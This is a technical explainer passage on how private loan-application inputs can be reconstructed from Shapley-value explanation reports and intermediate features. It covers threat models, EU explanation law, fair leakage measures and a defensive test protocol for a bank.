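# Reconstructing private inputs from model features and Shapley-value explanations

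## What is released, and how an input can be worked out from it

Input reconstruction uses numbers released by a machine-learning model's operator to work out what data someone gave the model. For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applications and refuse a customer whose score is too low. When the customer asks why, the bank provides an explanation report, which accounts for the model's output on that one application. The report lists how much the customer's income, age and debts each contributed to the score, such as income lowering it by 0.21 and age raising it by 0.04, but it omits the values of the inputs themselves.

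Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) use a similar example in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* and note that reports differ in what they show. A demonstration on Google's AI platform showed only the contributions, while those from IBM and SHAP, a widely used software library for computing contributions, also showed the private values. Anyone who obtains a report containing the private values already has the data. If the report shows only contributions, an outsider has to infer the income and age from them, and often can.

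The reconstruction can succeed even if the model has memorised nothing. The customer may well have applied after the bank finished building its model, in which case the application was never a training record (one of the records used to fit the model). Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) stress this point in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in computer security), their review of 25 attacks that use explanations. They treat an explanation report as sensitive data in its own right because it is computed from a private record.

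### Input features and intermediate features

A model here is a function f that turns a list of numbers x into an output f(x), such as a probability of default. Its parameters are the numbers inside f that its builders tuned on the training records. The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. An input feature is one entry of x, such as age or income. An intermediate feature is a number that the model computes from x and uses in later steps. A neural network can produce hundreds of these at each layer, and few correspond to anything with an ordinary name.

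Intermediate features normally stay on one computer. They leave it when two parties divide a model between them, as in split inference, where a phone runs the first layers and a server runs the rest, or in vertical federated learning, where organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a model jointly. *UIFV* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank and a financial technology company in that position. Each company keeps its raw data, runs them through a "bottom model" and sends the resulting intermediate features to an agency, whose "top model" turns them into a credit assessment. Below, H stands for any released numbers, whether intermediate features, output scores or the contributions in a loan report.

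### The Shapley value

The contributions in reports like the bank's are commonly Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output.

The calculation begins from a reference sample, a record whose values stand in for features treated as absent; an average customer would do. One then switches the features, one at a time, from the reference values to the values in the explained record, and notes how far the output moves when feature i has its turn. The size of that move can depend on which features switched earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

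sᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ f(P and i) − f(P) ]

Here n is the number of input features, and the sum runs over all n! orders of those features. P is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and f(P) is shorthand for the model's output when the features in P take their values from the explained record and all others take the reference values.

For example, suppose a model with two input features computes f = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂, the reference sample is (0, 0), and the explained record is (1, 1). The output is 0 at the reference and 4 at the record. The features can be switched from their reference values to the record's values in only two orders.

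| Order of switching | Move due to x₁ | Move due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first: (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| x₂ first: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The two values sum to 4, which is the output. In general, Shapley values sum to the output for the explained record minus the output for the reference sample, because the changes in output in each order add up to that difference.

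For any record (x₁, x₂), the same steps give s₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and s₂ = 2x₂ + x₁x₂/2. The first Shapley value depends on both features, so s₁ alone does not determine x₁. For example, s₁ = 1.5 for the records (1, 1), (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 4).

Using both Shapley values together narrows the record down to two candidates. Solving the equations for s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 2.5 gives (1, 1) and (−6, −2.5). If the features cannot be negative, like age and income, only the true record, (1, 1), remains. The output score would have narrowed things down far less, since infinitely many other records, including (4, 0) and (0, 2), also produce an output of 4. A full set of Shapley values has as many numbers as the record has entries, which partly explains why it can reveal so much.

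Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that groups the orders by which features come before i, so that the sum is over subsets of features instead of orders. There are still 2ⁿ subsets, and each requires a run of the model. For a credit record with 23 input features, explaining one decision takes about 8.4 million runs. The structure of linear models and of models built from decision trees allows exact values to be calculated with much less computation.

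For other models, services usually draw some orders at random and average over those. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes a method of this kind, called "sampled Shapley", which lets customers set the number of orders from 1 to 50. With 23 features, 50 orders need at most 1,200 runs of the model.

Sampling makes the released numbers noisy, and an attacker has to tolerate that noise. In the two-feature example, a service that drew a single order would report either (1, 3) or (2, 2) instead of the correct (1.5, 2.5). Luo and colleagues cite a standard guarantee that drawing r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) orders keeps the error in a Shapley value below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where r is the range of the single-order moves. If those moves span one unit, 50 orders guarantee an error below about 0.19 with 95% probability, and 185 orders guarantee one below 0.1. The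 guarantee covers the worst case, so typical errors should be smaller, but they can still matter. According to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, raising the number of sampled orders can change the reported contributions dramatically.

### Three families of reconstruction

Yang and colleagues sort reconstruction methods into three families, and the practical difference between them lies in what the attacker must already hold.

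Gradient-based methods require the most information, because the attacker needs both the model and the gradient that the target record produced during training. The gradient is the list of numbers that the training procedure uses to adjust each parameter. The attacker makes up a record, computes the gradient it would have produced, and keeps adjusting the record until the two gradients match. Sometimes the attacker can calculate the input directly instead. For a single artificial neuron that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the gradient for the weights equals the input times some number, and the gradient for the constant equals that number alone, so dividing the first by the second gives the input. However, training usually combines the gradients of a batch of many records, and Yang and colleagues note that reconstruction quality drops quickly as the batch grows.

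Model-information methods do without training gradients but still need the inside of the model. The attacker makes up a record, runs it through f, and adjusts it until the output matches the released numbers:

x̂ = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − H‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and the double bars denote distance. An efficient search uses the derivatives of f, so the attacker wants the model's parameters or, failing that, an imitation of the model. One method, called "gradient-based inversion attack" (GIA), builds an imitation from a small set of known records and their output scores. Despite its name, it belongs to the model-information family, because it uses no gradients from the victim's training. According to Yang and colleagues, it applies only to logistic regression and to neural networks without a nonlinear final step, and it repeats the whole search for every record.

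Feature-based methods need neither parameters nor gradients. The "features" in the name are the released numbers, which may be intermediate features or Shapley values. The attacker first collects pairs, each consisting of a record x whose contents the attacker knows and the numbers H that the system returns for it. The attacker then fits an inverse model g, a second model that maps released numbers back to inputs, by choosing its parameters θ to make the squared error over all the pairs as small as possible:

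θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ ‖g(H; θ) − x‖²

Finally, the attacker obtains a stranger's H and computes x̂ = g(H; θ̂). Neither step uses the original model f, so keeping its parameters secret does not block the attack. The 2022 attack by Luo and colleagues has this form, with Shapley values as H.

Researchers reconstructed images from features before the technique was used as an attack. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained networks to turn image features back into images so they could see what the features preserved. An earlier method searched for a matching image by following the derivatives of the feature computation. That search took about 6 seconds per image, while their trained network took about 5 milliseconds. The network also worked on a type of image feature that the search could not handle because it has no usable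 derivatives. An attacker using such a network would do nearly all the computation during training, before the first victim, and very little for each further record.

Other authors define these terms differently, so someone comparing papers should check which meaning each one uses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* that the field has no agreed definition of a "data reconstruction attack", and they use the term for recovering a model's training data. Oksuz and colleagues classify the recovery of an explained record as "model inversion".

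### Black-box access

A feature-based attacker typically needs black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs to the model and see what comes back, without seeing its parameters or gradients. An attacker who obtains enough matched pairs of inputs and outputs another way doesn't need to query the model.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and a common example is an attacker who holds data distributed like the training data. Luo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both describe attackers who hold such data but call the access black-box, so their use of the term allows the attacker more information than NIST's does.

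The label also leaves open what the service returns. Oksuz and colleagues point out that papers apply it to services that return only a yes or no, and equally to services that return a detailed explanation with every answer. Hidden parameters are compatible with either. (Google Cloud uses "black box" in yet another sense, for a model whose workings even its designers cannot explain.)

### When the inverse exists

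An inverse model can succeed if different inputs lead to different released numbers. The easiest case is a linear model, where each Shapley value is sᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰). Here wᵢ is the model's weight for feature i and xᵢ⁰ is that feature's reference value, so sᵢ depends only on xᵢ. An attacker can submit two records that differ in every feature and use their Shapley values to work out this straight line for each feature. The attacker can then calculate another person's record from its exact Shapley values, except for features whose weight is zero.

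With more complicated models, two records may share the same H. Dosovitskiy and Brox show that the best possible g under least-squares fitting then returns the average of all the inputs that share the output, weighted by how common they are. In the two-feature example, (1, 1) and (−6, −2.5) have identical Shapley values. If both were equally common among the attacker's pairs, the best possible g would return (−2.5, −0.75), which matches neither input.

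Luo and colleagues saw no such collisions in their experiments, and they propose deleting the affected pairs if any turn up. They do not conclude that the mapping from records to Shapley values is invertible in general. The attack only needs it to be one-to-one on the finite set of records the attacker works with. That seems fair, but two records whose Shapley values differ by less than the sampling error are nearly as hard for the attacker to tell apart as two with identical values.

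Reconstruction fails for an input feature that has no effect on the output. Under the definition above, its Shapley value is zero for every record, a property that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls "uninformativeness". If the two-feature model had a third input, the last digit of the customer's telephone number, and f did not use it, its Shapley value would be 0 whatever the digit, and no method could recover the digit from that value. When the model does use a feature, a Shapley value of zero often means that the customer's value equals the reference value, so an attacker who knows the reference sample can make a good guess at it.

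Luo and colleagues explain that when a feature has only a slight effect on the model's output, a wide range of values produces nearly the same Shapley value, and sampling noise hides the remaining differences. The features that most influenced the output are therefore usually the easiest to recover.

An inverse model still returns a value for every feature, even those about which H contains no information. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed some of their image features from greyscale pictures and trained the network to produce colour ones. It often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, left some people grey, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. Since the features held no colour information, the correct colours came from regularities in the training images. An inverse model for loan reports could likewise produce a plausible age for an applicant whose age had no effect on the score, from the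 ages of people with similar incomes and debts. The guess might be close, but it would be based only on what the other entries in the report imply about age.

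## Establishing who can see the released numbers and what they already know

Before testing whether anyone can reconstruct a loan applicant's record, an assessor needs to list who could obtain the released numbers, how they could get them, and what else they know. The applicant already knows her own income, but a stranger may learn a good deal from her Shapley values, especially if they hold similar records from elsewhere.

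### The caller, the data subject and the adversary

Oksuz and colleagues recommend naming three roles separately. The caller sends a record to the model, the data subject is the person the record describes, and the adversary is anyone who wants to learn something they are not entitled to know. One person can hold all three roles, as when an applicant submits her own details to copy the bank's model.

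In an attack on loan reports, the roles change partway through. The attacker first submits invented applications and keeps the reports the bank returns, so the attacker is both caller and adversary, and there is no real data subject. Later a real customer applies, the bank sends her a report, and the attacker gets a copy. At this stage the customer is both caller and data subject, and the attacker sends nothing to the bank.

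Checking the customer's password before showing her the report does not protect the copy. A query limit restricts only the invented applications, and Luo and colleagues needed only about 100 of those.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues identify five routes by which an explanation reaches an adversary. The most direct is release by the target, in which the service returns an explanation with its answer to the attacker's query. Aïvodji and colleagues used this route to copy a model. Each reply included a record that was close to the submitted one but would have received a different decision. After 1,000 queries, their copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. The operator can close or narrow this route by changing what the service returns.

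An attacker can derive explanations even when they are switched off, by training an imitation of the model on its ordinary predictions and running explanation software on the imitation. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers, and the explanations they generated improved the reconstruction of private images even when the target model provided none.

In second-hand disclosure, an attacker obtains a legitimate report about someone else after its holder shares it, leaks it or has it stolen. This route matters most for reconstruction. Of the 25 studies in the review, 13 copy models and nine infer whether a record was in the training data (one study does both). Only four reconstruct a record or a hidden attribute, and three of those consider an attacker who has obtained another person's report.

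Developers and auditors have privileged access, so they can compute explanations that customers never see. Cohen and colleagues measured how strongly each training record influenced the model's error on that record, and used the result to tell which records had been in the training data. An outsider could not do this, because the calculation requires the model and details of its training.

Finally, an operator may publish a global artefact, such as a simplified model that approximates the original for all inputs. Naretto and colleagues found that a simplified model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does. Once people download the simplified model, the operator cannot limit how often they query it.

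An attack can combine routes of access. Luo and colleagues' attacker learns from explanations that the target releases, then applies what it learned to a report obtained second-hand.

### What "black-box" leaves out

Milli and colleagues studied a service that kept its parameters secret but returned input gradients. Unlike training gradients, these show how the output would respond to a small change in each input feature. If the model is linear, one reply reveals all its weights. An imitation of a small neural network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when the service returned only labels. Both services count as black-box.

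Oksuz and colleagues therefore describe a threat by the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the model, the form of its predictions, the explanation and how they obtained it, any auxiliary data, and the number of queries they can make and adapt as they go. Auxiliary data are records the attacker holds that resemble those under attack.

A bank can look up most of these in its own systems, but it cannot inspect an attacker's auxiliary data. Luo and colleagues give the example of a rival bank that learns the feature names from a report and builds a realistic dataset. Any large lender already has data on its customers' incomes, ages and debts, so it would be unwise to assume that outsiders hold nothing similar. One of Luo and colleagues' two attacks needs no such data.

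### Legal duties to explain

In the European Union, a bank that refuses loans automatically must be able to explain the refusals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

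In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on 27 February 2025 on what that phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied also suggested that her credit was very good.

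An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the customer should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produce the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Vienna court asked what should happen if such a check required other people's data. If the customer received that data, she would be a potential adversary to the strangers it describes, even though she had done nothing wrong.

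The CJEU held that the customer had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

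None of this requires a bank to release Shapley values, let alone to several decimal places. The bank must give an explanation but has some choice over its form, so it could release a less revealing report. However, when a bank must tell a customer which data counted, it will often include those data in the same document.

Organisations other than the bank may also issue reports. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the CJEU's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company can therefore have to explain a lender's refusal.

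The GDPR rules may change. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the Commission's proposed amendments to Article 22, which covers automated decisions, and to the rules on access. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. A bank should check the outcome before finalizing the design of its reports.

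The revised Consumer Credit Directive sets a more specific rule for consumer loans, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. Its Article 18(8), in the text reproduced by LawPlayer, lets a consumer request a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. Because "involves" is broader than the GDPR's "solely", a loan officer's signature does not remove the duty to explain. The details depend on the country, since a directive takes effect through national law.

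The European Parliament's summary of the directive also indicates that a lender's record will contain income, expenses and other financial circumstances, which are the values an attacker would try to recover.

The position under the EU's AI Act is less clear. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk AI systems a right to an explanation from the organisation using the system. The right covers decisions in which a human takes part (Agent Liability EU, *EU AI Act Article 86*). Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions.

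However, a European Union amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those sections will now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the legislators listed the provisions they wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86.

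Existing loan models may remain outside the Act for longer. The amended Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, with separate terms for systems intended for public authorities. For a bank planning its reports in late 2026, the GDPR and national credit law are a firmer basis than the Act.

### How reports travel

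The customer is rarely the only person with a copy of the explanation. Luo and colleagues note that companies use explanations to check a model for bias and to notice when new applicants no longer resemble the people it was trained on. That work can involve sending the explanations to an outside provider. Customers may also post their reports on social media. Both companies and customers may send explanations unencrypted because contributions look much less sensitive than an income or a date of birth.

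The documented evidence of reconstruction comes from experiments. In the studies reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, breached storage, intercepted messages and shared reports are assumptions about how an attacker might obtain an explanation. The experiments show what an attacker could then do with it, but a bank cannot learn from them how often anyone tries. The bank might well not notice an attempt, because an attacker who already has a report does the final calculation on their own computer.

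Reports that print the inputs beside the contributions, like the 2022 demonstrations from IBM and SHAP, leave nothing to reconstruct. The assessor should therefore look for copies from which someone has removed the inputs, thinking the remaining numbers are safe to share. These copies are likely to accumulate in logs, monitoring systems and contractors' files.

### Commercial explanation tools in late 2026

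Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut down its programming interfaces on 16 March 2027. Google has also renamed the wider Vertex AI platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reported, so anyone looking for the tool may find the new name first.

Google Cloud still documents sampled Shapley for models that use tabular data. This is the kind of approximation attacked in 2022, although the software may have changed since then. The closure will stop attackers from collecting new pairs of inputs and explanations through the service, but it won't affect pairs they have already collected or reports customers have already received.

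The same tool offers example-based explanations, which Google Cloud describes as a list of the examples most similar to the input, typically from the training set. A bank that passed these examples on to an applicant would directly disclose other customers' data.

The evidence on Microsoft Azure and IBM's AIX360 comes from attacks by Luo and colleagues in 2022, and current versions may return different information. AIX360 and SHAP are software libraries that an organisation can install on its own computers, so an old version can remain in use for years after a newer one appears. A bank using any of these tools should submit a made-up application and inspect every field returned, including those its website hides from customers.

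### An exposure table for the loan service

Suppose the bank's online form returns a score and contributions to anyone who fills it in. Customers also get a letter listing their inputs beside the contributions. A contractor checks the model for bias using the contributions and scores but not the inputs. A phone retailer receives only the scores of customers who want a contract. The bank has also published a simplified version of its model.

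Testing for reconstruction should start with the contractor's files, because they cover every applicant and the bank is relying on the omission of the inputs to keep those people's data private.

| Possible adversary | What they see | How they obtain it | What they may already know | What they would still have to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Her own inputs, contributions and score | Released by the target | Her own record | Nothing |
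| Someone who intercepts her letter | The same | Second-hand | Her name and address | Nothing, because the letter prints the inputs |
| An employee of the contractor | Contributions and scores for all applicants | Second-hand | Feature names, results of test applications, perhaps similar records | Each applicant's inputs |
| A rival lender | Reports on applications it invented | Released by the target | Its own customers' records | Nothing yet; it first needs a report about a real applicant |
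| An employee of the phone retailer | A customer's score | Second-hand for the score; contributions derived by the attacker | Her name and address, results of test applications | Her inputs, starting from a single number |
| A developer at the bank | Parameters, training records and stored applications | Privileged access | How the model works | Nothing |
| A member of the public | The simplified model | Published global artefact | Perhaps the record of someone they know | Whether that person's record was in the training data |

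## Choosing a fair measure of the leak

Suppose the bank asks a tester to act as a dishonest employee of the contractor and reconstruct applicants' inputs from their contributions. The tester gets one input right for 98% of applicants. That could be a serious leak or no leak at all, depending on how often someone without the contributions would have been right. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, describe an attacker who uses an anonymised dataset to predict the sex of construction workers. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone who always answers "male" will be right 98% of the time, and the attacker has learned nothing about any particular worker from the dataset.

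The bank should choose its measure, and the guess an attacker has to beat, before the tester starts.

### Measures for tabular data

Luo and colleagues use mean absolute error. They rescale every input feature to run from 0 to 1, then average the gap between the reconstructed value x̂ and the true value x over m records and n features:

MAE = (1/mn) · Σ |x̂ − x|

An error of 0.1 is a tenth of the feature's range. For ages between 20 and 80, that is six years.

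One of their two attacks can abstain, so they also report a success rate, the share of features it estimates. The name is misleading because a wildly wrong estimate still counts as a success, so the rate means little unless the error is reported with it.

Average distance suits income better than marital status, where an answer is simply right or wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore count hits. For a record with M categorical features and L continuous ones:

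accuracy = (exact matches among the M + estimates within ε of the truth among the L) / (M + L)

They scale continuous features from −1 to 1 and set the tolerance ε to 0.2, which allows an error of a tenth of the range in either direction. That can be generous. If incomes in the data run from zero to £1,000,000, the tolerance is £100,000, and someone who guessed £50,000 for every applicant would be counted as correct for everyone earning up to £150,000.

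Yang and colleagues took this measure from *TabLeak* (2022), which sets each feature's tolerance at 0.319 of its standard deviation. If a feature follows a bell curve, always guessing its mean succeeds about 25% of the time, so an attack that scores 25% does no better than that guess. A bank could also choose tolerances by the harm involved, such as £2,000 for income and one year for age.

### The guess to beat

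Many papers compare their attacks with random guessing, which is a weak baseline. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, random guesses drawn from that range have a mean absolute error of 1/3. Always guessing the median, 0.5, reduces this to 1/4, because the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

The gap is wider for a lopsided feature. Suppose 90% of applicants answer "no" to a question, coded as 0, and the rest answer "yes", coded as 1. A guesser who draws answers at random in those proportions is wrong when the draw and the truth differ, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A guesser who always answers "no" is wrong 10% of the time.

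| Feature | Error of random draws | Error of always guessing the median |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Yes/no, with 90% "no" | 0.18 | 0.10 |

An attacker with an error of 0.15 on the yes/no feature beats random draws but does worse than someone who ignores the report, so the attacker may have learned nothing about the individual.

All the baselines in Luo and colleagues' study are random draws. On the Adult census dataset, draws from the real distribution had an error of 0.1933, compared with 0.0768 for their attack on Shapley values. They do not report the error of always guessing the median, but for any feature it must be between half the error of random draws and the full error, which here means between about 0.097 and 0.193. The attack on Shapley values therefore did better than guessing the median. The same attack on LIME, an explanation method that fits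 a simple model around one decision, had an error of 0.1878, which is slightly better than random draws but quite possibly worse than guessing the median.

The median is the best guess only for an attacker who knows nothing about the person. One who knows the person's job and postcode can do better. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined this in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* Attribute inference means working out one hidden property of a record, such as sex or race. Imputation is the statistical practice of predicting a missing entry from the other entries, without access to the model under attack. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks they tested. The best black-box attack did about as well as imputation.

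Francis and Wagner recount a similar problem at the US Census Bureau, whose first estimate greatly overstated the leak. In 2019 the bureau's chief scientist reported that an attacker could use published census tables to reconstruct the records of 46% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper then did about as well by assigning characteristics at random from national statistics. Francis later showed that assuming everyone on a block belonged to its majority race or ethnicity predicted those attributes better than the bureau's attack did. In 2023 the bureau used a fair baseline by excluding people in the majority on their block, and found that an attacker could still predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population.

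Francis and Wagner recommend using the strongest available guess, which they compute by removing the target person from the dataset and predicting the hidden value from everyone else. For a loan report, the tester needs to remove the applicant's report rather than the applicant. Comparing people in the training data with people outside it would miss the leak, since a report can expose people in either group.

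### What the explanation adds

The contractor sees scores as well as contributions. To find out how much the contributions add, the tester needs to run the same attack without them. Oksuz and colleagues call the difference marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

Here M is the attacker's performance, o the model's output, e the explanation, K the attacker's other knowledge and Q the number of queries allowed. If M measures error, the subtraction is reversed. For example, if the tester's error on income is 0.20 with the score alone and 0.08 with the score and contributions, the contributions reduce the error by 0.12.

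Everything else has to stay the same, including the effort put into each version of the attack. The tester should train a fresh inverse model on scores alone, because one trained on contributions will fail without them simply because its expected input is missing. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and colleagues that used explanations and did much better than older attacks. A version without explanations also improved substantially, so part of the gain came from the new querying procedure.

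The result depends heavily on K. Jayaraman and Evans measured how many of an attacker's 100 most confident predictions of Hispanic ethnicity were right. With 5,000 similar records, imputation was right 62% of the time and an attacker who could also see inside the model was right 64% of the time, a difference well within the noise. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. An assessor who tests only a well-informed attacker could therefore conclude that a release adds nothing, when it would add a good deal for an attacker who knows little. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's parameters. These worked when the attacker knew the range of valid pixel values and deteriorated rapidly as that knowledge became vaguer. Testing at two or three levels of knowledge is safer than picking one.

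A small marginal leakage can also mean that the score already reveals most of the information. If the bank is deciding whether to send the contractor both, it should compare the full attack with one that uses neither.

Equal numbers of queries may not be a fair match either. In the earlier example of a credit record, one sampled explanation took up to 1,200 runs of the model. An attacker who requests 100 explanations therefore benefits from up to 120,000 runs, compared with 100 runs for 100 scores. Requests are the right unit for judging a query limit or the attacker's bill, but they don't show how much computation went into each answer. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting both requests and computation where possible, along with how many numbers each reply contains and how precise they are.

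The size of a gain can be misleading too. Francis and Wagner point out that rises from 10% to 30% and from 75% to 95% are both gains of 20 points, but the second leaves far less doubt about the target. They prefer to divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives 0.22 and 0.80. This measure becomes oversensitive near 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% scores 0.90, though the difference could easily be measurement error.

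### What an average can hide

Suppose a bank's data has 23 features, each with evenly spread values. If an attacker recovers income exactly and guesses the median for the other 22 features, the average error falls only from 0.250 to 0.239. The bank would probably dismiss that drop as noise, even though the attacker knows every applicant's income. Errors in real attacks also vary by feature. On 12 features of a credit card dataset, Luo and colleagues' attack has an average error of about 0.12, but the error ranges from 0.052 for one feature to 0.281 for another.

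Abstention makes an attack's average error look better than it should. An attacker whose error is 0.05 on half the features and 0.25 on the rest has an overall error of 0.15. By declining to estimate the harder half, the same attacker can report 0.05 without having learned anything more. Luo and colleagues saw this in one experiment, where their attack without any data had a slightly lower error than the one with data because it estimated only about half the features. A simple correction is to fill in each missing estimate with the median guess before averaging.

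Averaging over people causes a similar problem, which researchers have studied most closely in membership inference, the task of working out whether a record was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two attackers in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone.

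They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly flags as training data, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records flagged by mistake. A simple attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images it marked most confidently as training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and with false positives held to 0.1% it found no training images. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports another attack that looked competitive on a measure averaged over all false-positive rates but failed at low ones.

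A low false-positive rate matters because most candidates are usually not in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are in it, and an attacker has a true-positive rate of 5%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker correctly flags 5 people and wrongly flags 99. At 0.1%, the number wrongly flagged falls to about 10.

Researchers disagree about how many people an attacker must expose for the attack to count. Carlini and colleagues think reliably exposing even a few is enough, but Wen and colleagues say that recovering a few samples accurately is not a successful reconstruction. Because they study reconstruction of the whole training dataset, Wen and colleagues measure success by the average distance from each reconstruction to the nearest real record and by coverage, the share of real records that are nearest to at least one reconstruction. A reconstruction is "exact" if the chosen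 distance is zero and "approximate" if it is below a stated limit.

For the bank, Carlini and colleagues' standard is better, since a customer whose income leaks is no better off if other customers' incomes stay private. Coverage is still worth reporting because it shows how many customers are affected. Francis and Wagner would largely discount an attack that works on one person in 10,000 because few attackers would bother with it. That reasoning is less reassuring when someone at the contractor already holds every applicant's report and can try the attack on all of them with almost no effort.

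Each loan report belongs to one applicant, so the tester should compare the reconstruction with that applicant's record rather than carry over the nearest-record comparison. Matching the reconstruction to the closest customer would give the attacker credit for inventing a plausible person.

### Measures for images

Yang and colleagues use two common measures for images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. For pixels running from 0 to 1:

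PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a closer reconstruction. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.01 gives 20 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

A blank image can score surprisingly well on PSNR. If pixel values were spread evenly across their range, random noise would score 7.8 decibels and a grey rectangle 10.8. In Wen and colleagues' tests of ten attacks on a set of faces, average scores ran from about 8 to 14. The grey rectangle would score differently on real faces, whose pixel values are not evenly spread, but a tester should still include it as a baseline or, better, use the average training face.

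The measures can also conflict with each other and with how similar the images look. For one attack, scores on a measure comparing the overall statistics of real and reconstructed faces improved as the victim's training set grew from 1,000 images to 20,000. Wen and colleagues then asked the AI model GPT-4o which of six reconstructions most resembled each of 1,000 real faces. It chose the one from the smallest training set for 349 faces and the one from the largest for 54. Oksuz and colleagues say that a blurred face may still identify someone, while a high SSIM may come mostly from the background. They suggest testing directly whether the reconstruction identifies the person or reveals a sensitive attribute.

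### A short test protocol

1. Choose one row of the exposure table and write down what that attacker sees and knows. List the features whose disclosure would cause harm, with a tolerance for each in pounds, years or whatever unit applies. Decide what result would stop the release.
2. Divide the records into a set for the attacker to learn from and a set of applicants for the final test. Choose the attack's settings without looking at the test applicants' true inputs.
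3. Measure the best guess available without the release. Try the median or most common value, then a model that predicts each feature from what the attacker already knows.
4. Run the attack with the score alone, then with the score and explanation, keeping the data, the number of requests and the tuning effort the same. Repeat with less auxiliary data.
5. Add some invented applicants with unlikely combinations of inputs, such as a 22-year-old with a large pension. An attacker who is only guessing from typical customers will get these wrong.
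6. Report the error and the hit rate for each sensitive feature, the number of applicants exposed, and how often the attacker abstained. For membership inference, give the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and, if there are enough records, 0.1%.
7. Test enough people to support the conclusion. Pinning down a hit rate near 50% to within five points either way takes about 380 applicants. If the attacker exposes none of 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

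## Rebuilding inputs from intermediate features and output scores

A model often computes more intermediate features than there are entries in the input record, which gives an attacker many values from which to reconstruct it. Output scores are the last numbers the model computes and usually the fewest. For example, a loan model that decides only whether to approve or refuse produces just one independent score.

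### Who receives the features

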